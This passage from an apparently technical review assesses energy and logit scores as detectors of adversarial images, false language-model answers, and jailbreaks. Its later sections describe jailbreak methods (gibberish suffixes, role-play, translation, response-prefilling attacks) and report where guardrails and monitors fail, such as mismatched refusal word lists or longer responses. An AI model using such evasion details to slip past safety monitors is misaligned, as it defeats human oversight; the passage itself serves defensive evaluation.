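HALO's accuracy of 84.22% is about ten points below that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier, which is a large loss for a system that rarely faces attackers. On CIFAR-100, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 50% when both groups were attacked. HALO did much better with German traffic signs as the normal data and Textures as the outliers. Attacking both groups then lowered its AUROC only from 99.75% to 94.25%. These two groups look very different, so small changes to the images are less likely to make the detector confuse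 the two.

HALO normally uses GEN as its score, but energy works equally well. In one comparison, energy had an AUROC of 91.12% and GEN had 91.13% without an attack, and each fell to 62.66% when both groups were attacked. The attacker had full access to the network and changed the average log probability of the classes, which equals the energy when the logits sum to about zero. The attack may therefore have been close to a direct attack on energy, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not report a direct one.

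### Scoring an input by its worst neighbour

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged. PRO, introduced by Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looks for small changes that make an input seem less familiar. If g(x) is a score that is higher for familiar inputs, the new score is

g*(x) = min over changes δ of at most r per pixel of g(x + δ)

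PRO is based on the premise that small changes lower the scores of outliers more than those of normal images. It approximates the minimum by taking a few steps that reduce g and keeping the lowest score it finds.

In principle, this search could undo an attack. Suppose an attacker raises an outlier's score from 0.4 to 0.95 by changing each pixel by at most ε. If r is at least ε, the search area includes the original outlier, so an exact search would return 0.4 or less. But a search that wide would also lower the scores of normal images, and finding the exact minimum for a neural network is very hard. PRO also allows much smaller changes than most attacks do. For CIFAR-10, one of its settings allows a total change of 0.005, less than a sixth of the common attack limit of 8/255.

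Chen, Yeh and colleagues applied PRO to softmax-based scores and used energy only as a baseline. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, PRO raised GEN's average AUROC from 90.30% to 91.79%, compared with 90.00% for energy. On ImageNet, PRO slightly lowered GEN's AUROC, from 76.85% to 76.62% for near outliers and from 89.76% to 89.32% for far ones. The researchers did not attack the detector, so these results don't measure its resistance to attack.

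Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, later attacked PRO on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. When they disguised outliers, PRO with GEN had an AUROC of 10.54%, compared with 3.51% for GEN alone. When they altered normal images to cause false alarms, the figures were 55.99% and 26.04%. The attacks were designed against GEN alone, without accounting for PRO's search, so an attacker who accounted for it might do better.

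### Adding noise and taking the median

Stoica and colleagues' own method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and scores them. An attack that depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes may fail on many of the copies. ROSS takes the median score M, which a few extreme values barely affect, and the median distance D of the scores from M. Scores should vary less across copies of a familiar input, so D should be smaller.

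Let c be the value that 95% of medians exceed on held-out normal images. With higher scores meaning more familiar, the final score is

M, if M is at most c

c + (M − c) × (1 + 0.05/D), if M is greater than c

With c = 5, an input with M = 7 and D = 0.05 scores 9, while one with M = 7 and D = 0.5 scores 7.2. Inputs with medians below c get no bonus for stability, because some outliers have steady but low scores.

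Energy is one of the four scores that Stoica and colleagues protect in this way. The table gives its AUROC on CIFAR-10, in percent, with and without ROSS. Each attack altered only one group of images.

| Limit on each pixel | Energy, outliers disguised | ROSS with energy, outliers disguised | Energy, normal images altered | ROSS with energy, normal images altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.20 | 80.57 | 72.34 | 78.01 |
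| 4/255 | 22.85 | 69.96 | 51.22 | 71.48 |
| 8/255 | 3.24 | 51.17 | 20.79 | 56.99 |

ROSS helps a lot against small changes, but against changes of 8/255 it performs close to chance when an attacker disguises outliers. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC at that size is about 44% under either attack. HALO does much better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but it requires retraining the classifier.

The noise also makes detection worse when there is no attack. ROSS with energy had an AUROC of 84.42% on unaltered CIFAR-10 data, compared with the 90.00% that Chen, Yeh and colleagues report for plain energy on the same benchmark. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.25 lowered the AUROC of ROSS with GEN from 84.72% to 58.84% without an attack.

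These attacks targeted the original score, not ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues also briefly report an attack on the whole defence, with five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255. It was weaker than the simpler attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They argue that an attacker gets more precise guidance from the original score than from an average over noisy copies. But an attacker who knows the whole defence can still use the simpler attack, so the weaker result suggests that the adaptive attack was not the best available. Their figures may therefore overstate how well ROSS would resist a determined attacker.

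### Certified detection

A detector that withstands the attacks it was tested against may still fail against a better one. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks. Their own detector, ProoD, has a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

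ProoD combines the classifier with a second network that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is normal. The final probability of label y is

q(x) × (classifier's probability of y) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the final confidence cannot exceed q(x) + (1 − q(x))/K. For example, with ten classes and a q(x) of at most 0.2, the limit is 0.28.

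ProoD calculates an upper bound on the q(x) an attacker could reach. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take, then works layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest possible output of every unit. During training, it lowers the upper bound on q(x) for a set of outliers. The resulting guarantee applies to disguised outliers. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out altered normal images because protecting those tends to reduce accuracy.

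For CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.6/255. ProoD's accuracy was 95.60%, compared with about 91% for GOOD, an earlier certified detector. GOOD had to apply the bounds to the classifier itself, which restricted it to fairly shallow networks. ProoD applies them only to the second network, so the classifier can have any design.

The guarantee is weak for similar-looking outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the guaranteed AUROC was about 42%. Real attacks may leave the AUROC above this lower limit, but the guarantee does not rule out a detector that does worse than guessing. Developers can strengthen the guarantee by making the second network rate inputs as more likely to be outliers, but this makes detection somewhat worse when there is no attack.

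ProoD uses softmax confidence, but the same kind of calculation could bound an energy score. Energy falls when any logit rises, so replacing every logit with its highest possible value gives a lower bound on the energy an attacker could reach. However, these bounds become very loose in deep classifiers, the same problem that limited GOOD.

### Why large gains from detection need scrutiny

ProoD's guarantee doesn't help with altered normal inputs, and there is a theoretical reason to expect slow progress on those. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject inputs, and it is robust on a picture if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version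 within ε.

The new classifier first runs the detector and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 of that input for one the detector accepts, and returns the label the detector gives it.

Suppose an attacker has changed a picture by at most ε/2. The original picture is then within the search area, and the detector accepts it, so the search can always succeed. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most ε/2 from the altered one and therefore at most ε from the original. The detector correctly labels every picture it accepts within ε of the original, so the new classifier is also correct.

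Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of it differently. The ability to reject inputs therefore lets a system withstand changes twice as large, but by this measure it adds little else.

The search makes the constructed classifier too slow for most practical uses, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector. Tramèr argues that a large claimed gain should still be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data and the evidence at the time suggested that a lack of data limited robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power did.

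For example, a detector that is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 implies a classifier that is robust on 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier without extra data was robust on about 79%. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

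The same check applies to a classifier with an energy threshold, since it also either labels or rejects each input. A claim that such a system resists nearly all adaptive attacks at 8/255 would need unusually strong evidence. No such claim is made for the trained verifier described earlier, which stops fewer than half of the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at that limit.

Tramèr's theorem does not cover disguised outliers, so it is not a direct test of claims like those in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024). Their detector, AROS, uses a network trained so that the effects of small changes to the input die away as the input passes through it. Its score comes from a trained two-way output, not from energy. They report an AUROC of 80.1% for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 under attack, compared with 37.8% for earlier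 work. HALO reached 48.85% on the same pair with both groups attacked at 8/255.

Mirzaei and Mathis used strong attacks, including an adaptive one, so there is no specific reason to dismiss the result. But a detector that separates two groups of pictures while an attacker alters both is a robust two-class classifier, so a 42-point gain deserves as much scrutiny as a similar gain in robust classification.

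## Can energy scores show when a language model's answer is false?

A language model can give a fluent but false answer to an ordinary question, even when no one is attacking it. The input may be familiar to the model, so an energy score has to measure how well the answer fits what the model has learned. Energy scores help detect false answers for some models and question sets, but for others they rate false answers as more reliable than true ones.

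### Two kinds of token energy

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities, and the system then picks a token.

Researchers use two different energies for a position. One applies the classifier formula to the whole vocabulary and takes minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. The other is simply minus the logit of the chosen token. They usually average either one over the answer. At T = 1, the two are related by

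chosen-token energy = all-token energy − log(probability of the chosen token)

The two can rank answers differently. Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary writes two answers of two tokens each, always choosing the first token.

| Answer | Logits, first position | Logits, second position | Mean all-token energy | Mean chosen-token energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 2, 1 | 10, 2, 1 | −11.00 | −11.00 |
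| B | 11, 11, 1 | 10, 10, 1 | −11.19 | −10.50 |

The model gives both tokens in answer A a probability close to 1. At each of the two positions in answer B, it splits the probability evenly between two tokens, so B had only a 25% chance of being written. B is still more familiar according to the all-token energy, because two large logits give a larger sum than one, whereas A is more familiar according to the chosen-token energy.

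The all-token energy also does not depend on which token the model picked. If a model could continue a sentence with either "Paris" or "London", the energy at that position is the same whichever it picks, and can differ only at later positions.

Averaging can hide an error in either version. If nine tokens have an energy of −20 and the one token that states a wrong date has −10, the mean is −19. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a 2026 paper on how models represent false answers internally, avoids some of this dilution in its baselines. They use only the tokens of the exact answer and take the mean, maximum or minimum of those tokens' logits.

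### Semantic Energy

Semantic entropy is the best-known way to detect false answers by sampling. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. If four of five equally probable answers mean the same thing and one differs, the entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 0.50. If all five agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are wrong.

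Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out to fix this. Their method keeps the sampling and grouping but replaces the probabilities with chosen-token energies:

1. Sample n answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning.
3. Average the chosen-token energies within each answer.
4. Add up these averages within a group and divide by n.

A group's score depends on both its size and its logits. Suppose five answers have mean energies of −20, −21, −22, −19 and −18. If they all agree, the group's score is −20. If only the first three agree, that group's score is −63/5 = −12.6, which counts as less reliable. Two questions can therefore get different scores even when all the answers to each one agree, whereas semantic entropy would score them the same.

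*The Energy of Falsehood* (2026) uses the name "semantic energy" for a different quantity, the probability of a logical contradiction as estimated by a separate language model.

Ma and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on factual questions in Chinese (CSQA) and English (TriviaQA). For the AUROC, wrong answers count as anomalous. The last two columns cover only questions on which all sampled answers agreed. All figures are percentages.

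| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, full agreement, AUROC | Wrong answers, full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 24.9 |
| ERNIE, CSQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 23.0 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 14.1 |

Semantic entropy scores exactly 50% in the full-agreement cases, so the average gain there is about 13 points. The last column shows that a model can give the same answer every time and still often be wrong, as Qwen3-8B was in 44% of such cases on CSQA.

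The gain is less impressive at a fixed threshold. In the same group of CSQA questions, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct answers also accepted 80.3% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 such questions, the monitor would flag about 87 of 442 wrong answers and 28 of 558 correct ones. About 40% of the answers it accepted would still be wrong, compared with 44% without a monitor.

The comparison also lacks an important baseline, the average log probability of the answers. Semantic entropy is constant when all the answers agree, so any score that varies and has some connection with correctness would beat it, including average log probability. Ma and colleagues compare their method only with semantic entropy and a version of energy that skips the grouping, so their results don't show whether the overall level of the logits adds anything to ordinary probabilities.

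### Plain energy as a baseline

Papers that propose other detectors often include plain energy for comparison, and their results vary widely. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) proposes HIDE, a detector that measures how strongly a model's internal representation of its answer depends on that of the prompt, and tests it on four question sets. Two supply a passage that contains or supports the answer, and two rely on what the model knows. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over the four sets, for five of the models. "Log probability" is the average over the answer's tokens.

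| Model | Energy | Log probability | HIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.99 | 56.75 | 71.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.63 | 45.56 | 72.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.25 | 56.71 | 73.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.49 | 45.07 | 73.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 76.73 | 44.25 | 73.24 |

On the three Llama models, wrong answers tended to have lower energy than correct ones. On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, energy detected wrong answers better than HIDE did. On TriviaQA alone, energy's AUROC ranged from 27.43% on Llama-3-8B to 92.34% on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Reversing the score would help the Llama models but would lower Gemma's AUROC from 76.73% to 23.27%. An operator would therefore need labelled answers from each model to know whether high or low energy signals a wrong answer.

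The formula that Chatterjee and colleagues give may be part of the problem. It takes the log-sum-exp of the logits that follow the prompt, before the answer begins, so the score could reflect how hard or unusual the question is, but not which answer the model gives.

*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) averages the all-token energy over the answer, with T = 0.7. Their own detector instead measures how much a model's internal representations vary between tokens and change between layers. The next table gives the AUROC of plain energy, in percent, on school mathematics (GSM8K), university-level theorems (TheoremQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (Belebele). A dash means that the paper's main comparison gives no result for that combination.

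| Model | GSM8K | TheoremQA | MMLU | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.73 | 52.53 | 52.26 | 39.45 |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 69.97 | 77.86 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 73.69 | 67.30 | 56.37 | 46.81 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 64.35 | 49.41 | 91.67 | 94.34 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | 53.90 | 41.76 | – | – |

Energy beat the average probability of the most likely token in 10 of these 16 combinations. This advantage is slight and far from dependable. With the same DeepSeek-distilled Llama model, energy separates correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly on Belebele but not at all on TheoremQA.

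The high scores may come from detecting unfinished answers rather than confident falsehoods. That model writes out long chains of reasoning, and Ding and colleagues cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens. They counted anything without the exact correct answer as a hallucination, so unfinished answers would count too, and those might be easy to spot. Every probability-based score in the comparison also reached at least 88% on MMLU and 91% on Belebele with this model, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

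### HalluField and the Calibrated Entropy Score

Some detectors are described in terms of energy but don't use the level of the logits. *HalluField* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) defines the "free energy" of an answer as the sum of −log(probability) over its tokens. These are softmax probabilities, which don't depend on the logits' level.

HalluField runs the model on the question at an ordinary temperature and then at several higher ones, which make the model's choices more random. It computes a weighted sum of the resulting changes in the free energy and entropy of the token probabilities. Vu and colleagues expect a correct answer to start in a stable, low-energy state, so raising the temperature should change it a lot. They expect a hallucinated answer to start with high energy and change less.

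HalluField's thermodynamic score was no better by itself than semantic entropy across nine models and four question sets. Its AUROC was higher in 14 of 36 comparisons, lower in 18 and tied in four, and both methods averaged about 78%. Adding semantic entropy to HalluField raised the average to about 80% and beat semantic entropy alone in 27 comparisons, so the two scores seem to carry partly different information.

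HalluField takes about 0.0001 seconds per question to calculate, compared with 41 seconds for semantic entropy, which needs another language model to group the answers. Both methods also require generating extra answers, and neither figure includes that time.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) presents the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which needs only one answer per question. It uses the entropy of the token probabilities at each position, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The method first collects these entropies from a set of reference answers. For a new answer, it finds the share of reference entropies at or below the answer's mean entropy, and the share at or below its maximum entropy. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. For example,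 if the shares are 70% and 98%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98), or about 0.83.

Using the maximum as well as the mean helps with the dilution problem, because one very uncertain token can then raise the score of a long answer. The reference set also puts each model's entropies on a common scale.

Villani and colleagues tested CES on ten models and eight question sets. A version whose reference set needs no correctness labels had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, close to the best average of 6.16. But it did only slightly better than the average entropy of the tokens. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its mean AUROC over the eight sets was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for token entropy. On GPT-4o-mini, it was 67.8%, compared with 67.4%. The reference answers were the same ones used in the test, which could raise CES's scores slightly.

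They didn't test energy, but their results are relevant to the baseline missing from the Semantic Energy paper. On GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy scored only 57.8% on average, about ten points lower than the average entropy of a single answer scored. A score that beats semantic entropy may therefore still not beat ordinary token probabilities.

### Ranking scientific hypotheses

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the level of the logits adds anything. The study used 1,323 scientific papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, a model received the background and research question, followed by one of 16 candidate hypotheses. The candidates were the paper's own hypothesis and 15 plausible but incorrect alternatives.

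They scored each candidate by its average log probability and, separately, by its average chosen-token energy. By the identity above, the two scores differ only by the all-token energy, so any difference in the results comes from the level of the logits. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each score ranked the paper's own hypothesis first. Guessing would give 6.25%.

| Model | Log probability | Chosen-token energy |
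|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 41.1 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| Phi-4 | 32.7 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2 | 13.5 |
| All seven | 33.1 | 32.8 |

The level helped three models and hurt four, and the overall results are almost identical. As Rajwal and colleagues point out, the 53.1% for the smallest model comes from the best of 14 combinations, chosen after the results were known.

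They suggest that energy failed on Gemma 2 2B because Gemma 2 compresses its largest logits towards a fixed limit. The HIDE results seem to conflict with that explanation, since plain energy did better on two larger Gemma 2 models than on the three Llama models. But the tasks and kinds of energy differed, so the explanation could still fit both results.

All seven models ranked the correct hypothesis first for 167 papers by log probability, but for only three by energy. If the models' successes were independent, the expected number of such papers would be below one for either score. The log probabilities therefore reflect something that the models largely share, while the energies depend much more on the individual model.

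Rajwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5, whose provider does not expose its logits, to read all 16 candidates and list the best five. GPT-5 put the correct one first 16.6% of the time, about half as often as energy or log probability did using much smaller models. Log probability beat GPT-5 as clearly as energy did, so the result supports reading a model's probabilities directly, but not energy in particular. The comparison also used only one prompt and one prompted model, released in August 2025.

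Another figure understates GPT-5's performance. The correct hypothesis beat an alternative in only 37.4% of head-to-head comparisons, which is below chance. This figure counts a correct hypothesis outside the top five as losing to all 15 alternatives. Placing it in the middle of the 11 unlisted candidates instead would raise the figure to about 57%.

Experts wrote the published hypotheses, which may rank first because they read more fluently than the alternatives rather than because they are true. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the papers date from 2024 or later and the two Llama models that did best with energy scores had training data ending in December 2023.

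### From low energy to a true answer

Using energy to judge whether an answer is true relies on two assumptions, either of which can be wrong. The first is that low energy indicates that the model is confident, and the second is that confidence indicates that the answer is correct.

The first fails when the level of the logits differs for reasons unrelated to confidence. As with classifiers, the training loss doesn't determine that level, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies. A shift in the level can reverse a Semantic Energy ranking.

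Suppose all five answers to one question agree and have a mean energy of −10, while three of five answers to another question agree and have a mean energy of −15. The scores are −10 and −9, so the first answer looks more reliable. Subtracting 8 from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the scores become −2 and −4.2, and the second answer now looks more reliable.

An operator could reduce this problem by comparing each energy score with scores from the same model on similar questions, much as CES does with entropies. But the D2HScore results show that energy's usefulness can change a lot between question sets, even for one model, so a reference built from reading-comprehension questions might help little with mathematics.

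The second step fails when the model has learned something false. If its training text repeats a misconception often enough, the false answer can have large logits, high probability and full agreement across samples. Villani and colleagues note that no test of token entropies can work if true and false answers have the same distribution of entropies. The same holds for energy. A better-calibrated score would measure the model's confidence more accurately, but it would still indicate high confidence in the misconception. Catching such errors takes outside evidence, such as a document to check the answer against.

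Many operators can't compute either energy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of detecting hallucinations in models available only through a provider's service, notes that such services commonly return the text and sometimes the log probabilities of tokens. Log probabilities are logits with the overall level removed. Their exponentials sum to 1, so the all-token energy calculated from them at T = 1 is zero at every position. The chosen-token energy becomes −log(probability). An operator who has only log probabilities can still use CES or the average log probability, but loses anything that the level of the logits might have added.

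## Can energy scores flag harmful requests and forbidden actions?

An input can be unusual compared with a model's training data without being forbidden by any rule people have made, and a forbidden input can resemble the training data.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "How long should I boil an egg?" | "My neighbours are away this week. How can I get into their house without anyone noticing?" |
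| Unusual | The egg question in medieval Latin verse | The burglary question followed by forty random characters |

A monitor that flags unusual text would flag both inputs in the bottom row and accept both in the top row, so it would wrongly flag the Latin verse and miss the fluent burglary question. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold strict enough to catch the burglary question would also flag a large share of harmless questions.

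Better calibration wouldn't help either. Suppose a bank lets its assistant discuss mortgage rates on Monday and forbids this on Tuesday. If nobody retrains the assistant or adds the new rule to its instructions, a question about rates produces the same logits on both days. Its energy is therefore also the same, so no fixed threshold can accept the question on Monday and flag it on Tuesday.

### When harmful requests look strange

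Unusualness can still be a useful clue if attackers write strange text. Many attackers try to jailbreak a model, which means wording or altering a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of unreadable characters, which an anomaly score might catch.

The closest test of this idea uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text. That average is the chosen-token energy computed from log probabilities. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) review guardrails, components that block harmful requests or answers, and conclude that perplexity filters work only against attacks that add unreadable text. Only two of the 45 guardrails in their main table are perplexity filters. Most of the others judge what the text means or compare a model's internal activity with its activity on known attacks.

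In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a perplexity filter on six kinds of jailbreak prompt. It let through 62% of the prompts with optimised character strings and 100% of the other five kinds, which included readable role-play prompts, translated requests and attacks spread over several turns. The filter's threshold came from other data, and a stricter one would have caught more prompts but raised more false alarms. However, an attacker can ask for something harmful in ordinary wording once a filter blocks strange text.

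### Three warning signals in diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions, predicts all of them at once, and fills them in over many steps. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, derive three signals from the logits that such a model computes along the way:

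- **Starting ratio:** the total probability of 36 refusal tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", divided by that of 32 compliance tokens, such as "sure" and "here", before the model has filled any position. A high ratio raises the alarm.
- **Drift:** how quickly the logits at the masked positions turn away from their starting direction during the first half of the process.
- **Ratio slope:** how quickly the logarithm of the refusal-to-compliance ratio changes during the first quarter.

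The "energy" in this work is the logarithm of the ratio, not the log-sum-exp of the logits. If the refusal tokens have a total probability of 12% and the compliance tokens 2%, the ratio is 6 and its logarithm is about 1.8. Adding 5 to every logit changes neither the ratio nor its logarithm, but lowers the ordinary energy score by 5.

The starting ratio therefore measures how inclined the model is to refuse, which it learned from safety training, rather than how unusual the request is. Without that training, the ratio would presumably have little connection to harm.

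Bach and colleagues tested the signals on 920 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones, using responses of 128 tokens. They sent the harmful requests directly and through three known attacks. PAD and DIJA place text in the response area before the model starts, and anchoring interferes part-way through. The last column gives the share of harmful cases caught when the combined monitor flags about 5% of harmless requests. The other columns are AUROCs, and all figures are percentages.

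| Model and requests | Starting ratio | Drift | Ratio slope | All three | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, direct | 94 | 43 | 30 | 83 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 45 | 90 | 39 | 87 | 14 |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 17 | 89 | 28 | 87 | 8 |
| LLaDA-8B, late anchoring | 94 | 91 | 92 | 96 | 84 |
| Dream-7B, direct | 96 | 67 | 25 | 86 | 78 |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 39 | 52 | 98 | 95 | 85 |
| Dream-7B, DIJA | 11 | 92 | 76 | 90 | 56 |
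| Dream-7B, late anchoring | 96 | 67 | 97 | 96 | 94 |

The signals complement one another. The starting ratio ranks most DIJA cases as safer than harmless requests, but drift separates the two groups well. Combining the signals gives an AUROC of at least 83%, but the share of cases caught ranges from 8% to 94%. On LLaDA-8B, the drift values for attacks and harmless requests differ on average but overlap at the extremes, where a monitor must set its threshold to keep false alarms low.

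Even with the better results, most alarms would be false if harmful requests were rare. Suppose LLaDA-8B receives 10,000 requests, including 100 direct harmful ones. The monitor would catch about 75 of those and flag about 505 harmless requests, so 87% of its alarms would be false.

Some correct alarms would also add little protection, because a signal that measures the inclination to refuse will tend to flag requests the model was going to refuse anyway. The main models already refused 60% to 80% of direct harmful requests.

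The harmless requests included 250 questions that sound dangerous but aren't. With thresholds set to flag 5% of everyday requests, each signal flagged at most 4% of these questions. Alarming words alone therefore didn't raise the flag rate, which is encouraging for distinguishing forbidden requests from unusual ones.

### Does the theory guarantee detection?

Bach and colleagues argue that a successful attack must trigger at least one signal. They define a barrier where the logarithm of the ratio is zero, with refusal on the positive side and compliance on the negative side. Their theorem gives a minimum for how much the model's predictions must change to move from +δ to −δ. This minimum is proportional to δ² and inversely proportional to the time taken, so doubling δ quadruples it if the time stays the same.

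The argument has a gap for attacks that alter the starting point. An attack that starts close to the barrier, as PAD and DIJA do, has a small δ, so the theorem requires very little change from it. The starting ratio doesn't cover this case because it flags only high values. On LLaDA-8B, the threshold that flags 5% of everyday requests is a ratio of 5.01, so a request exactly at the barrier, with a ratio of 1, passes. Drift often ranks PAD and DIJA correctly in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

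The experiments don't test the guarantee against a determined attacker either. Bach and colleagues varied one setting at a time in two known attacks and found no version that both evaded the signals and produced harmful content. They leave attacks optimised against the detector to future work. In the image tests described earlier, such attacks reduced the energy score's detection from weak to almost none.

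### Language, length and labels

The signals depend on whether the word lists match the language of the request. The share of direct harmful requests caught by LLaDA-8B's monitor fell from 78% to 6% when the requests were in Chinese and the word lists were still in English. The model still refused 73% of the Chinese requests, but it refused in Chinese, with tokens that weren't on the lists. New lists derived from Chinese examples raised the AUROC of the starting ratio from 80% to 96%, but Bach and colleagues don't report how many requests the full monitor would catch with them.

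Longer responses also weakened the monitor. On LLaDA-8B, it caught 82% of direct harmful requests with 64-token responses but only 32% with 512-token ones, even after recalibration.

Bach and colleagues describe the signals as training-free because they don't require changing the model's weights. But their automatic method for choosing the word lists uses 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, so someone still has to label the prompts. More labels help in some cases. A small classifier trained to combine the three signals raised the share of DIJA cases caught on LLaDA-8B from 21% to 54%, with 10% false alarms. But on Dream-7B, the same approach lowered the share of PAD cases caught from 91% to 78%.

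### SelfGrader: asking the model for a grade

SelfGrader also reads logits, but it first asks the model to grade a request from 0 to 100. The prompt includes a description of what counts as harmful and examples with grades. SelfGrader takes the logits of the 101 number tokens at the first output position, without waiting for the model to write a grade. It turns them into probabilities with softmax and computes the average grade, ignoring the least likely numbers.

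It then repeats the process with a prompt that asks how harmless the request is. The final score is

½ × harmfulness grade + ½ × (100 − harmlessness grade)

and SelfGrader blocks the request if the score is above 50. For example, if the model puts 60% of its probability on a harmfulness grade of 90 and 40% on 70, the average is 82. With a harmlessness grade of 15, the score is ½ × 82 + ½ × 85 = 83.5, so SelfGrader blocks the request.

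This is a learned judgement expressed through logits. The softmax removes their overall level, and a familiar request can get a high score if the model classifies it as harmful. The score also depends on the question asked, so the same request can get a different score if an operator changes the description and examples to match a new rule, as the bank in the earlier example would need to do.

When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the examples, the share of jailbreak prompts that got through rose from 2.5% to 70.3%. Without the harmlessness question, the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from 1.9% to 29.3%. Reading the logits of number tokens is therefore not enough to make a good monitor.

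The next table compares SelfGrader with other guardrails that check the request before the model answers. The results are averages over the six kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Guardrail | What it uses | Jailbreak prompts let through (%) | Added time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Probability of the text | 93.7 | 0.20 |
| Llama Guard | A safety model's verdict | 70.1 | 0.71 |
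| WildGuard | A safety model's verdict | 39.0 | 4.77 |
| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning, then a verdict | 24.1 | 11.90 |
| SelfGrader | Logits of numerical grades | 2.5 | 0.77 |

Two gradient-based methods let through about 8% of attacks, but they took at least 27 seconds per request and blocked many harmless requests. Another guardrail, QGuard, let no attacks through but blocked nearly every harmless prompt, so a low pass rate for attacks means little without the false-alarm rate.

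An attack that gets past the guardrail may still fail to produce a harmful answer because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it must also get past the model's own safety training. Without a guardrail, 10.0% of the attacks succeeded on this model. The perplexity filter reduced that to 9.5%, and SelfGrader to 0.1%.

SelfGrader did worst on translated requests, where 11.8% got through. No requests got past it in an attack that randomly searches for additions to a prompt that make the guardrail allow it, while 47.1% got past Llama Guard. This is better evidence than a non-adaptive test, but random search is probably a weaker attack than following the gradient of the score, as the attacks on image monitors did.

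Zhang, Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the score can be from the ideal grade under the chosen rule, given enough good examples. The limit includes any errors in the example grades, plus 100 times the sum of two other errors, one of which measures how imperfectly the model applies the rule. If those two errors add up to 0.2, the score could be off by 20 points, plus any errors in the example grades. The theorem doesn't show that these errors are small for a real model.

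### Training an energy model on violations

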